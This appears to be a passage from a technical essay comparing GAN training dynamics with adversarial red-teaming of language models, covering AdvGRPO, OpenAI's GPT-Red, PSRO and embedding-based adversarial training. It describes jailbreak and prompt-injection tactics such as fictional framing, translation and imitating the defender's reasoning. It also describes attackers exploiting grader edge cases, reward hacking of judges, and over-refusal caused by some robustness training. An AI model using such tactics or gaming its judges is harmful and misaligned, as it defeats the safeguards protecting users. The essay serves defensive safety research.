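Bullwinkel and colleagues used GRPO in June 2026, although Paulus and colleagues had found it unstable for co-training. AdvGRPO first trains the attacker alone for up to 200 steps against GPT-4.1. It then pairs this attacker with an untrained Qwen2.5 defender and alternates between them, training each for ten steps while the other is frozen. Half of the defender's training requests are benign, and the defender is rewarded for answering them helpfully.

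Giving the attacker a head start addresses an imbalance that also occurs in GANs. When both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. An attacker trained beforehand wins often enough at first to give both models a useful training signal.

AdvGRPO also scores the attacker on several things, including the response it draws and the quality of its prompt, and normalises each score before adding them. Suppose the prompt score counts half as much as the response score. One attack scores 0.1 for the response and 0.2 for the prompt, and another scores 0 and 0.8. The weighted sums of the raw scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so training favours the second attack, even though it failed. If each score is first rescaled within the pair, the first attack gets +1 for the response and −1 for the prompt, and the second gets the reverse.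 The weighted sums are then +0.5 and −0.5, so training favours the first attack, which worked.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed each part in turn and trained every version three times. The table gives the mean ASR and standard deviation across the runs.

| Version | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Scores added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
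| Turns of one step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| No attacker pretraining | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

The full method has the lowest mean in every column, but three runs are limited evidence for differences of this size. Only the effect of attacker pretraining on HarmBench reaches two standard errors. Without pretraining or separate normalisation, results on WildJailbreak varied about three times as much between runs, so the main benefit of these parts may be avoiding a bad run.

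The length of the turns made little difference. The game $xy$ gives no reason to expect longer turns to help, because taking ten steps against a frozen opponent is the same as taking one step ten times as large. The players still follow a closed loop, but a more elongated one.

These rates can't be compared with AdvGame's. Paulus and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether responses were harmful, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each benchmark. Even the untrained Qwen model has a WildJailbreak ASR of 69.6% in one paper and 85.9% in the other.

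### Why GRPO was stable in one system and not the other

In AdvGame's GRPO runs, rewards fluctuated strongly and the defender's validation reward declined. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe all their runs as stable, including those without pretraining, separate normalisation or ten-step turns. So none of these three features alone can explain the difference in stability, although one might make up for the absence of another.

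AdvGRPO also used a stronger judge than AdvGame, GPT-4.1 instead of a Qwen model, and its judge's scores combined several criteria. It trained small adapters instead of all the weights. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings or rewards might improve their GRPO version of AdvGame, and alternating GRPO also worked in *MAGIC*.

The two papers also use different evidence of stability. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely mainly on the defender's helpfulness on benign requests, which stayed high throughout. This measure can miss cycling, because the attacker and defender can cycle for a long time without affecting how the defender treats ordinary requests. In their main run, both models' rewards fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps.

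### Varied words, one tactic

AdvGRPO's attacks lacked variety under GRPO, with the attacker almost always presenting the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that preserve token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. One adds an entropy bonus when entropy falls too low. The other, OPEFO, rebalances the updates that raise and lower entropy. They tested both on a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1.

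| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO had little effect. With the bonus, the attacker used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but each still put the same request in a harmless fictional or professional frame. The bonus also lowered ASR by ten points, and a bonus 50% larger made the attacker's text incoherent.

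Token entropy measures variety in wording, but the attacker needs variety in tactics. If an attacker always asks for a crime novel but has 1,000 equally likely ways to open the request, its openings have about 10 bits of entropy and its choice of tactic has none. The judge rewards whichever tactic works, and neither remedy encourages the attacker to try another. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding a reward for new strategies, similar to Beutel and colleagues' style reward, or training against a more varied group of defenders.

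The narrow attacks may also limit the defender. In the main runs, a defender co-trained with the 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced the ASR on WildGuardTest from 23.7% to 1.7%, but reduced it only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN's role-playing prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training once the attack reward levels off, because further training could overfit the defender to the few tactics the attacker still uses.

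## GPT-Red: one attacker against a population of defenders

AdvGRPO's attacker settled on one fictional framing, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggested training against more varied defenders. OpenAI did this on a far larger scale with GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026. They started the attacker from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it with roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model.

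GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. Some are indirect, like those Beutel and colleagues tested, and are hidden in material that the defender reads during a task. Others are direct, sent as chat messages that try to override higher-priority instructions.

### The loop and its rewards

Most rounds start from an ordinary task that OpenAI already uses to train its models. The program picks a defender, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data. The attacker can test drafts of the text on the defender and revise them, but only the final version counts. The program inserts that version, the defender continues its task, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

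The attacker may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, because otherwise it could win by editing parts of the conversation that no real outsider controls. Programs and language models check each attack against these limits, and an invalid attack gets a reward of 0. Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and call the checks highly effective, but they give no error rate.

The rewards depend on the type of task.

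| Task | Basis of the score | Attacker earns reward when | Defender earns reward when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Mostly a program | the defender breaks a higher-priority rule | it keeps the rules |
| Indirect injection | Checks specific to the task | the defender carries out the injected goal | it resists and finishes the original task |
| Harmful request | A rubric | the answer is close to a maximally harmful one | the answer is far from it |

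As in AdvGame, the rewards for indirect injection are not zero-sum, and the attacker gains nothing by provoking gibberish. The defender also can't win by abandoning every suspicious task. The rubric for harmful requests doesn't prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything, because a refusal gets the lowest possible harm score.

A program is a more predictable judge than a classifier, but attackers exploit its mistakes too. In one example, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such edge cases.

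### Dips and recoveries

To study the dynamics, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on direct injection, with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered during training. They report that each dip came when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and that the attacker then switched to another. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more complex attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning, came later. The paper plots the success rate as a curve but gives no figures for the size or number of the dips.

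The generator that kept circling the ring of Gaussians could have produced a similar curve. A success rate measured only against the current opponent doesn't show whether a strategy is new or an old one that works again.

### Checkpoints against checkpoints

The remedy is to save copies of both models during training and test attackers and defenders from different stages against each other, as Wen and colleagues also did for *MAGIC*. The table gives made-up success rates, in percent, for two runs with three checkpoints each.

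| Attacker | Progress: defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Cycling: defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

In both runs, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the current defender at every checkpoint, so the training curves are identical. In the first run, later attackers do better against every defender, and later defenders do better against every attacker. In the second run, the attacker alternates between fiction and translation attacks, and the defender forgets how to resist whichever one it isn't currently facing, so the first attacker works as well on the third defender as on the first.

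GAN researchers had used such tables before. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) reported a tournament between 20 checkpoints from one GAN trained on images of house numbers. Later generators were stronger, and their average win rate tracked progress about as well as a standard image-quality score.

Wallace and colleagues report that later GPT-Red attackers were "nearly monotonically better" against all defender checkpoints, earlier and later. If the attacker had been returning to old strategies, some early attackers should have matched or beaten later ones. This is good evidence that the attacker made progress in these experiments. It is weaker evidence about the defender, which might still have forgotten some old attacks. In a separate curve, the defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily and ended higher than with frozen attackers.

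A table can still miss a cycle that is longer than the run. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that a player who seems dominated may belong to a cycle that is only partly visible. For example, paper looks like the stronger strategy in a table with only rock and paper, and the cycle appears only when scissors is added.

The table also contains only strategies found during training, so it can't show a weakness that no saved attacker exploits. It doesn't measure variety either. Olsson and colleagues warn that a generator with little diversity can do well in their tournament, because the discriminators judge one sample at a time.

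Players from a single run may also have adapted to each other's habits. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues tested this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) by pairing players from separate runs that differed only in random seed. In a game of laser tag, the players' combined reward fell by 34% to 72%, depending on the map. Training against mixtures of opponents reduced the drop to between 5.5% and 15%. Including models from other runs in the table can reveal this problem.

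### Why several defenders help

In preliminary experiments with a single learning defender, GPT-Red's attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Self-RedTeam also used one learning defender, but its attacks stayed fairly varied. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why, and Wallace and colleagues give no numbers for the collapse. They say that adding more defenders, especially ones resistant to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's particular weakness.

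The attacker's ability to query the defender first is important here. Suppose three styles of attack have these success rates against two defenders:

| Attack | Defender A (%) | Defender B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Translation | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Role-play | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An attacker trained only against defender A learns to use fiction. If it faces A or B at random and can't tell which, its best single choice is role-play, which succeeds 40% of the time. If it can query the defender first, it can use fiction on A and translation on B, and succeed 55% of the time. But if role-play worked 60% of the time on both, the attacker could use it every time. Adding defenders therefore keeps the attacks varied only if the defenders have different weaknesses.

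Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that succeeded against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. Since the defenders were frozen, the tailoring came from differences between them, not from co-training. The test doesn't measure how much the attacks on any one defender varied.

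According to the paper, the defenders in the full GPT-Red run trained at the same time as the attacker and came from a suite of past models up to GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't report how many defenders there were or compare the full run with a single-defender run of the same size.

### Mixtures of opponents in games

Researchers who train game-playing programs had already developed a general method for this. In Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each side keeps a population of policies:

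1. The program plays every policy against every opposing policy and records the results in a table.
2. From this table, it calculates how often each side should use each of its policies.
3. Each side trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture, and adds it to its population.

The method depends on how the second step weights the opponents. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives repeated best responses, which can cycle. Equal weights give fictitious play, which Ge and colleagues adapted for GANs. Using the table's Nash equilibrium as the weights gives double oracle, which reaches an equilibrium of the full two-player game if every best response is exact, though in the worst case it has to add every possible strategy first.

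DeepMind used a population to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of the training. The Elo rating measures strength against a set of test opponents. The last column gives the win rate against whichever past version was hardest to beat, averaged over training.

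| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46 |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69 |
| Past versions, favouring those that win most | 1,273 | 70 |
| Half current version, half favoured past versions | 1,540 | 71 |

Training against the current version made the program strong but prone to forgetting. Training equally against all past versions prevented much of the forgetting, but the program improved more slowly, presumably because it played many games against weak opponents. Combining the two gave the best result on both measures.

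The full AlphaStar league also included exploiters, which don't need to beat everyone. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a plain-language account of the project, compares them to training partners who expose a friend's flaws. Some exploiters train only against the current main players, to find their weaknesses. The program periodically resets exploiters to an earlier starting point so that they look for new strategies. In the simplified setting, adding both types of exploiter raised the main players' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

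Vinyals and colleagues also ran a tournament among all players from the league's history. At each point in training, the equilibrium of the table of results gave little weight to old players, so they concluded that the league was not cycling.

GPT-Red has a population of defenders, but the paper describes no exploiters or rule for weighting opponents by their results. The attacker can also query an opponent before choosing an attack, while a StarCraft player has to discover its opponent's strategy during the game.

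### A forerunner from 2023

Ma and colleagues had already applied PSRO to red teaming, with populations of both attackers and defenders. Their models had 3 billion parameters and held three-round conversations, with a fixed toxicity model as the judge. The attacker also received a reward when its messages differed in meaning from those of the rest of its population.

They measured exploitability, the total that both sides could gain by switching to a best response. If $U$ is the attacker's expected reward, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_D$ are the two sides' mixtures, it is

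$$\max_a U(a,\sigma_D) - \min_d U(\sigma_A,d)$$

This is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Over 15 iterations it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, in units of the reward. But training finds only approximate best responses, so the true value may be higher.

Ma and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different iterations against each other. The last attackers raised the success rate against the untrained defender from 40% to 70%. The last defenders brought the untrained attacker's success rate close to zero. When the last attackers were tested against the last defenders, about 10% of attacks succeeded.

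Models trained against one fixed opponent did worse. An attacker trained this way drew replies with an average toxicity score of +10.0 from that opponent, but −6.9 from defenders in the population (positive scores mean harmful). This shows that a changing opponent helps, but Ma and colleagues did not compare the populations with a single co-trained pair, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of having several opponents.

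They explain the need for populations with an idea from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). The height of the top represents the strength of strategies, and its width at each level represents the number of cycles there. Players at a wide level need many different opponents to get past the cycles. Ma and colleagues saw the spread of payoffs grow and then shrink during training, and took this as the shape of a spinning top. This is weak evidence, since the spread would also grow and shrink if one side pulled ahead and the other caught up. Also, Czarnecki and colleagues tested their hypothesis on symmetric games, in which both players have the same options, unlike an attacker and a defender.

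Among later systems, *CoER* (2026) saves a population of attackers produced by co-training and uses them to attack two other language models. The defender then learns by imitating 5,760 demonstrations, some of which show those models completing tasks safely under attack. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) still trains one attacker and one defender, both based on Qwen3-8B.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI used the trained GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, its next production model. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On groups of attacks and tasks held out from training, it resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the group. In an indirect-injection exercise against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In a similar exercise against GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of its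 attempts succeeded. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6. It also says, without giving figures, that the training did not reduce general abilities or increase needless refusals.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of that exposure. GPT-Red could revise its attacks while testing GPT-5.6, but its weights had stopped changing before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, much as AlphaStar's exploiters trained against the main players.

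## What the cases share and where the analogy fails

The nine cases differ in several features that GAN theory assumes. The first table shows who scores each output and how that score is used to train the model that produced the output.

| Case | Output | Scorer | Does the scorer learn? | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ and the one-parameter GAN | One number | Discriminator | Yes | Gradient through the scorer |
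| Ring of Gaussians | Points in a plane | Discriminator | Yes | Gradient through the scorer |
| SeqGAN | Sentences | Discriminator | Yes | Policy gradient |
| GAD | Answers to prompts | Discriminator | Yes | Policy gradient |
| Fixed-judge red teaming | Attacks | Classifier | No | Policy gradient |
| Self-RedTeam | Attacks and answers | Classifier | No | Policy gradient |
| AdvGame | Attacks and answers | Language model | No | Preferred and rejected pairs |
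| AdvGRPO | Attacks and answers | Language model | No | Policy gradient |
| GPT-Red | Prompt injections and answers | Programs and language models | No | Reinforcement learning |

The second table describes the game and what remains of it after training.

| Case | Zero-sum? | Moves first | Target distribution | Player kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ and the one-parameter GAN | Yes | Generator | A mean or a single point | Generator |
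| Ring of Gaussians | With the original loss | Generator | Eight clusters | Generator |
| SeqGAN | Not exactly | Generator | Real text | Generator |
| GAD | In its value function | Student | Teacher's answers | Student |
| Fixed-judge red teaming | Only one player learns | Attacker | None | Attacker and its attacks |
| Self-RedTeam | Apart from the bonuses | Attacker | None | Defender |
| AdvGame | No | Attacker | None | Defender, and the attacker for testing |
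| AdvGRPO | Partly | Attacker | None | Defender |
| GPT-Red | Not for indirect injections | Attacker, after trial queries | None | Attacker, to train later models |

### A target to match

A GAN's real data determine what the generator should produce and how often, but an attacker has no such data to match. Even a complete list of working attacks wouldn't determine how often the attacker should use each one.

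*Right in the Right Way* shows what a target adds by training a story-writing model with and without one. In the version without a target, a fixed language-model judge compares each story with a human one and supplies the whole reward. This raised the win rate but narrowed the range of genres, tones and other features. The other version multiplies the judge's verdict by a discriminator's estimate of how likely the story is to be human. It raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22% and kept the stories considerably more varied than the judge alone did.

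If the discriminator is optimal, its average contribution to the reward is

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's distribution and $\rho$ the human one. With data that are half cats and half dogs, this comes to 0.50 for an even mix, 0.40 for 90% cats and 0.33 for cats alone. A fixed judge that scores cats and dogs equally gives all three the same reward.

Without a target, lost variety is also hard to measure. Tava compared each trained attacker with its untrained version and found that the first and third runs kept almost the same share of their original spread, 64% and 62%. But fictional and hypothetical framings made up 79% of successful attacks in the first run and only 32% in the third, where three other tactics had between 17% and 30% each. On the ring of Gaussians, counting clusters would show which run had lost more. Attack length also affects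 the measure, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings and the attacks had grown to as much as twice their original length. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss from 37–39% to 28–32%.

### Cycling with and without forgetting

The correct discriminator score for a sample depends on how often the generator produces it. That is why the GAN with only two outcomes cycled even though both players always gave exact best responses. If a fixed judge looks only at the prompt and the answer, however, the defender's best answer to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. If learning one answer never disturbed another, the defender would gain nothing by undoing what it had learned.

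Suppose fiction attacks start with a 60% success rate and translation attacks with 50%. The attacker always uses whichever style works better, and each round of defender training halves the success rate of the style it used. After ten rounds, both rates are below 2%. Now suppose that, each round, the unused style also regains half of the success rate it has lost. The attacker then alternates between the two styles indefinitely, succeeding about 40% of the time with fiction and 33% with translation.

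In this setting, cycling happens because the defender forgets old attacks, so a larger defender or a training set that includes those attacks should reduce it. The GAN's two networks would cycle even without forgetting how to score any sample, because the correct scores keep changing.

The exception is a game in which the reward depends on something the defender can't see. In AdvGame, the defender has to guess whether an ambiguous prompt, such as the question about locks, came from a harmful seed. The probability that it did, 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) in that example, follows the optimal discriminator's formula, with harmful and benign seeds in place of real and generated samples. The defender has the same problem as a discriminator, and the attacker can gain by changing how often it sends each prompt, so GAN-like cycling is most likely on ambiguous requests.

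A judge that learns adds a third player. Christofferson and Yanez (2022), in *Three-Player Game Training Dynamics*, studied a game with payoff $\theta\phi\psi$, in which one player tries to raise the product and two try to lower it. In most of their runs, training settled at a point that was optimal for two players but not for the third. Training could reach the equilibrium when the update order was changed so that the maximising player moved first. When two of the three players did not interact directly, the game behaved much like $xy$. Neither toy game closely describes TriPlay-RL's judge, which learns from other models' votes and is not rewarded for either side's success.

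### Which player is kept

At a GAN's equilibrium, the discriminator outputs ½ for every input and is no longer useful. If the defender corresponds to the discriminator, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' mapping, the same endpoint would be a defender that can't tell harmful requests from benign ones. The rule that an attack must keep its seed's intent prevents this. An attacker that turns a harmful request into a truly benign one violates that rule, whereas a GAN generator may copy the data exactly.

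Mode collapse also has different consequences in the two cases, because the finished product is the generator in a GAN but the defender in safety training. A collapsed attacker narrows the defender's training data, and the damage depends on how well the defender generalises. The evidence on that is mixed. AdvGRPO's narrow attacks may have limited its defender, but Self-RedTeam's least varied attacks produced one of its most robust defenders. Measuring attack variety therefore can't replace testing the defender on attacks from other sources.

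GPT-Red is closer to a GAN in this respect, because OpenAI kept the attacker and used it to train GPT-5.6. Any tactic the attacker had lost by then would be missing from the attacks it wrote for GPT-5.6.

### Gradient penalties on text

A gradient penalty needs an input that can change slightly. Words can't, but the list of numbers that represents each one inside a language model, its embedding, can. Researchers have used this to train defenders against small, harmful shifts in the embeddings. If $L$ is the defender's loss at the embeddings $e$, the worst shift $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ gives approximately

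$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(e+\delta) \approx L(e) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_e L(e)\|$$

For small shifts, training on the worst case is therefore much like adding a gradient penalty to the defender's loss.

Shifting the embeddings is attractive mainly because it is fast. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that searching for text attacks during training often takes too much computation, and describes MixAT, a hybrid method that adds some text attacks with little extra computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies the shifts to activations inside the network instead.

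Most shifted embeddings don't match any text that anyone could send, so it isn't obvious that training a model to resist them should help against real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation in the case of linear transformers, a simplified kind of language model. For these models, a bound on the error under text attacks falls as the shift permitted in training grows.

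Liu and colleagues found that training for such robustness can make a model refuse safe requests. They compared Self-RedTeam with a version of latent adversarial training that almost eliminated harmful answers. That version also reduced the share of XSTest's safe but suspicious-looking requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 92.4% to 0.4%, and the share that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered from 94.8% to 55.2%. Self-RedTeam kept both models above 94%. In the one-parameter GAN, too strong a penalty flattened the discriminator until it scored everything nearly alike. A defender that refuses almost everything is similarly insensitive to its input, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same. Weaker shifts or more benign training data might have prevented the excess refusals.

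In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested embedding attacks for prompt injection. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injection, optimised them for five or ten steps to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the injected instruction, and then trained the model to resist. Across six versions, injections on a standard test succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text injections. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from the original model's 46.5% to as low as 25.9%.

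The security results in that comparison are less damaging than they look. Chen and colleagues also trained the same model, with the same loss, on strong text attacks, each the best of 240 attempts. It scored 2.3% on the standard test, again no better than with fixed injections. But this training made adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model, 1.5 to 14.5 times less successful. The standard test evidently misses much of what adversarial training improves, and the paper gives no adaptive-attack results for the embedding versions.

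A different penalty concerns the model's own weights. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy to maximise

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\phi$ the weights. The idea is that a reward obtained through the scorer's mistakes often disappears after a small change in the policy, so the penalty steers training toward flatter regions. In one experiment, a small model solved school mathematics problems for a language-model judge. The gradient grew sharply just as the model began to exploit the judge, and the penalty prevented this. Their theory assumes continuous actions and a distance between them, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define for text.

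Ackermann and colleagues' penalty is closer to consensus optimisation than to R1, but it penalises each player only for its own gradient. In the game $xy$, the first player controls $x$ and its gradient is $y$. Penalising $y^2$ gives that player no reason to change $x$, so if each player penalises only its own gradient, the two keep circling. Consensus optimisation stops the circling because it also penalises each player for the other's gradient. Ackermann and colleagues' penalty may therefore help an attacker or defender avoid exploiting the judge, but there is no reason to expect it to stop the two from cycling.

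### Extragradient updates on a language model

A language model has tested the extragradient method in a preference game, where the goal is to write answers that beat any other model's. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, give each possible answer a score in the list $\theta$, which determines its probability under the policy $\pi$. If $P\pi$ lists each answer's chance of beating one drawn from $\pi$, then one update is

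$$\theta^{(t+1/2)} = (1-\eta\beta)\,\theta^{(t)} + \eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \eta P\pi^{(t)}$$

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta\beta)\,\theta^{(t)} + \eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \eta P\pi^{(t+1/2)}$$

The first line is the trial step. The second line starts again from $\theta^{(t)}$ but uses the trial policy as the opponent. The KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, pulls the scores toward those of the reference model, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$.

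Zhou and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Each update multiplies the bound on its distance from the equilibrium by $1-\eta\beta$. Noise in the updates leaves a remaining error but doesn't slow convergence. But the theorem requires $\eta$ to be at most $1/(\beta+2n+1)$ for $n$ possible answers. With 1,000 answers and $\beta=0.01$, the bound takes about 139,000 updates to halve. Ordinary text allows vastly more answers, so the guarantee is of no practical use there.

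In small simulations, the trial step helped most when the KL penalty was weakest. We would expect this from the $xy$ example, since a strong penalty already damps the rotation.

They then trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using another Gemma model as the judge of preferences. The extragradient model beat the starting model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for online mirror descent, which omits the trial step. It beat the mirror-descent model in 56% to 58% of direct comparisons, but won only 51% to 53% against magnetic preference optimisation, another method with a last-iterate guarantee. The same judge supplied the training signal and decided these comparisons, so the gains could partly reflect that judge's quirks.

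The game is easier than attacker-defender training in that both sides have the same task and one policy can play both. The published accounts of Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, AdvGRPO and GPT-Red describe no extragradient or optimistic gradient steps. Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame comes closest, with its choice of the better defender response.

### Averaging, turns, old outputs and variety

Researchers have tried the other GAN remedies on language models, though not always in both settings.

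| Remedy | With a learned discriminator | In attacker-defender training |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | – | Large gain in AdvGame with DPO, large loss with GRPO |
| Several steps per turn | Depends on the balance between the players | Little difference in AdvGRPO |
| Training on old outputs | Clear gains in RARO and GAD | Used in DuoGuard and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* |
| Several or past opponents | No gain in ScratchGAN | Used in GPT-Red and by Ma, Yang and colleagues in 2023 |
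| Reward for variety | – | More variety, usually with somewhat less success |

The evidence is strongest for training on old outputs. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also stores expert and model answers for its discriminator, updates the discriminator several times per policy update, and limits the size of each word's reward.

Populations are harder to assess without a comparison against a single co-trained pair.

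Unlike their GAN counterparts, rewards for variety in attacker training have no reference for how much variety is enough. PacGAN's discriminator learns how much two samples should differ by looking at pairs of real ones. For an attacker's novelty reward, an engineer has to choose the weight, and too large a weight encourages attacks that are new but useless.

### Failures with the same cause

A GAN discriminator can forget an old cluster for the same reason a defender can forget an old attack, which is that each is trained on its opponent's recent output. Replaying older output is a suitable remedy for both. GAD's frozen discriminator and a red-teaming judge also fail in the same way, when training moves the outputs away from those they learned to score. However, only a discriminator gets labels for the new outputs automatically.

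If all the attacks in a batch use one tactic, the attacker may have collapsed onto that tactic or may be rotating through several. Only later batches show whether the attacker moves on. In Tava's runs, fictional and hypothetical framings became the most common kind of successful attack at update 7, 17 or 18, depending on the run, and remained so through update 24. This looks like collapse, although the runs were short.

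Tava limited the size of each attacker update in several ways, and no run broke down, but the attacks still narrowed. The limits may have slowed the narrowing, but there was no comparison run without them to test this.

Learning can also stall for different reasons in the two settings. A GAN's generator stops learning when the discriminator's output is flat, whereas Tava's attacker learned nothing from groups of attacks that all failed or all succeeded. The share of groups with both successes and failures rose from 39% early in training to 89% at the end. Giving partial credit for near misses, or giving the attacker a head start as in AdvGRPO, can create differences in reward within a group.

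### The actor-critic comparison

One could reply that this exaggerates the gap, because a GAN is a form of reinforcement learning. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) made the connection precise. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions, the critic learns to predict the reward, and the actor trains on the critic's predictions.

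A GAN can be described as an actor-critic method, with the generator as the actor and the discriminator as the critic, in an environment that randomly shows the critic either a real image or one the actor has made. The reward is 1 for a real image and 0 otherwise. The actor can't see the real image, and nothing it draws affects which image the environment shows, so the true policy gradient is always zero. But the critic learns only that certain features tend to accompany a reward, and the actor, which is trained on the critic's predictions, learns to add them. Once it does, the features no longer predict a reward, and the critic lowers their value. The two become opponents because the actor is pursuing a reward it cannot influence.

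This supports carrying ideas between GANs and systems such as GAD, where a learned discriminator supplies the reward. It also explains why an attacker with a fixed judge is different. A better attack makes the defender fail more often, so the true policy gradient isn't zero, and the judge doesn't lower a tactic's score once it becomes common. GRPO also doesn't train a critic.

Pfau and Vinyals also point out that when an actor can see everything relevant in a fixed environment, some deterministic policy is always optimal. An attacker that sends its single best prompt every time follows such a policy. Its repetition looks like a GAN's mode collapse, but in this setting it is the result of ordinary reinforcement learning succeeding at its task.

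Researchers expected methods that encourage exploration in reinforcement learning to help GANs produce more varied samples, and they suggested using minibatch discrimination, a GAN technique, in reinforcement learning. The choice of method matters when training attackers, because AdvGRPO's entropy bonus varied the wording of attacks but not the tactic.
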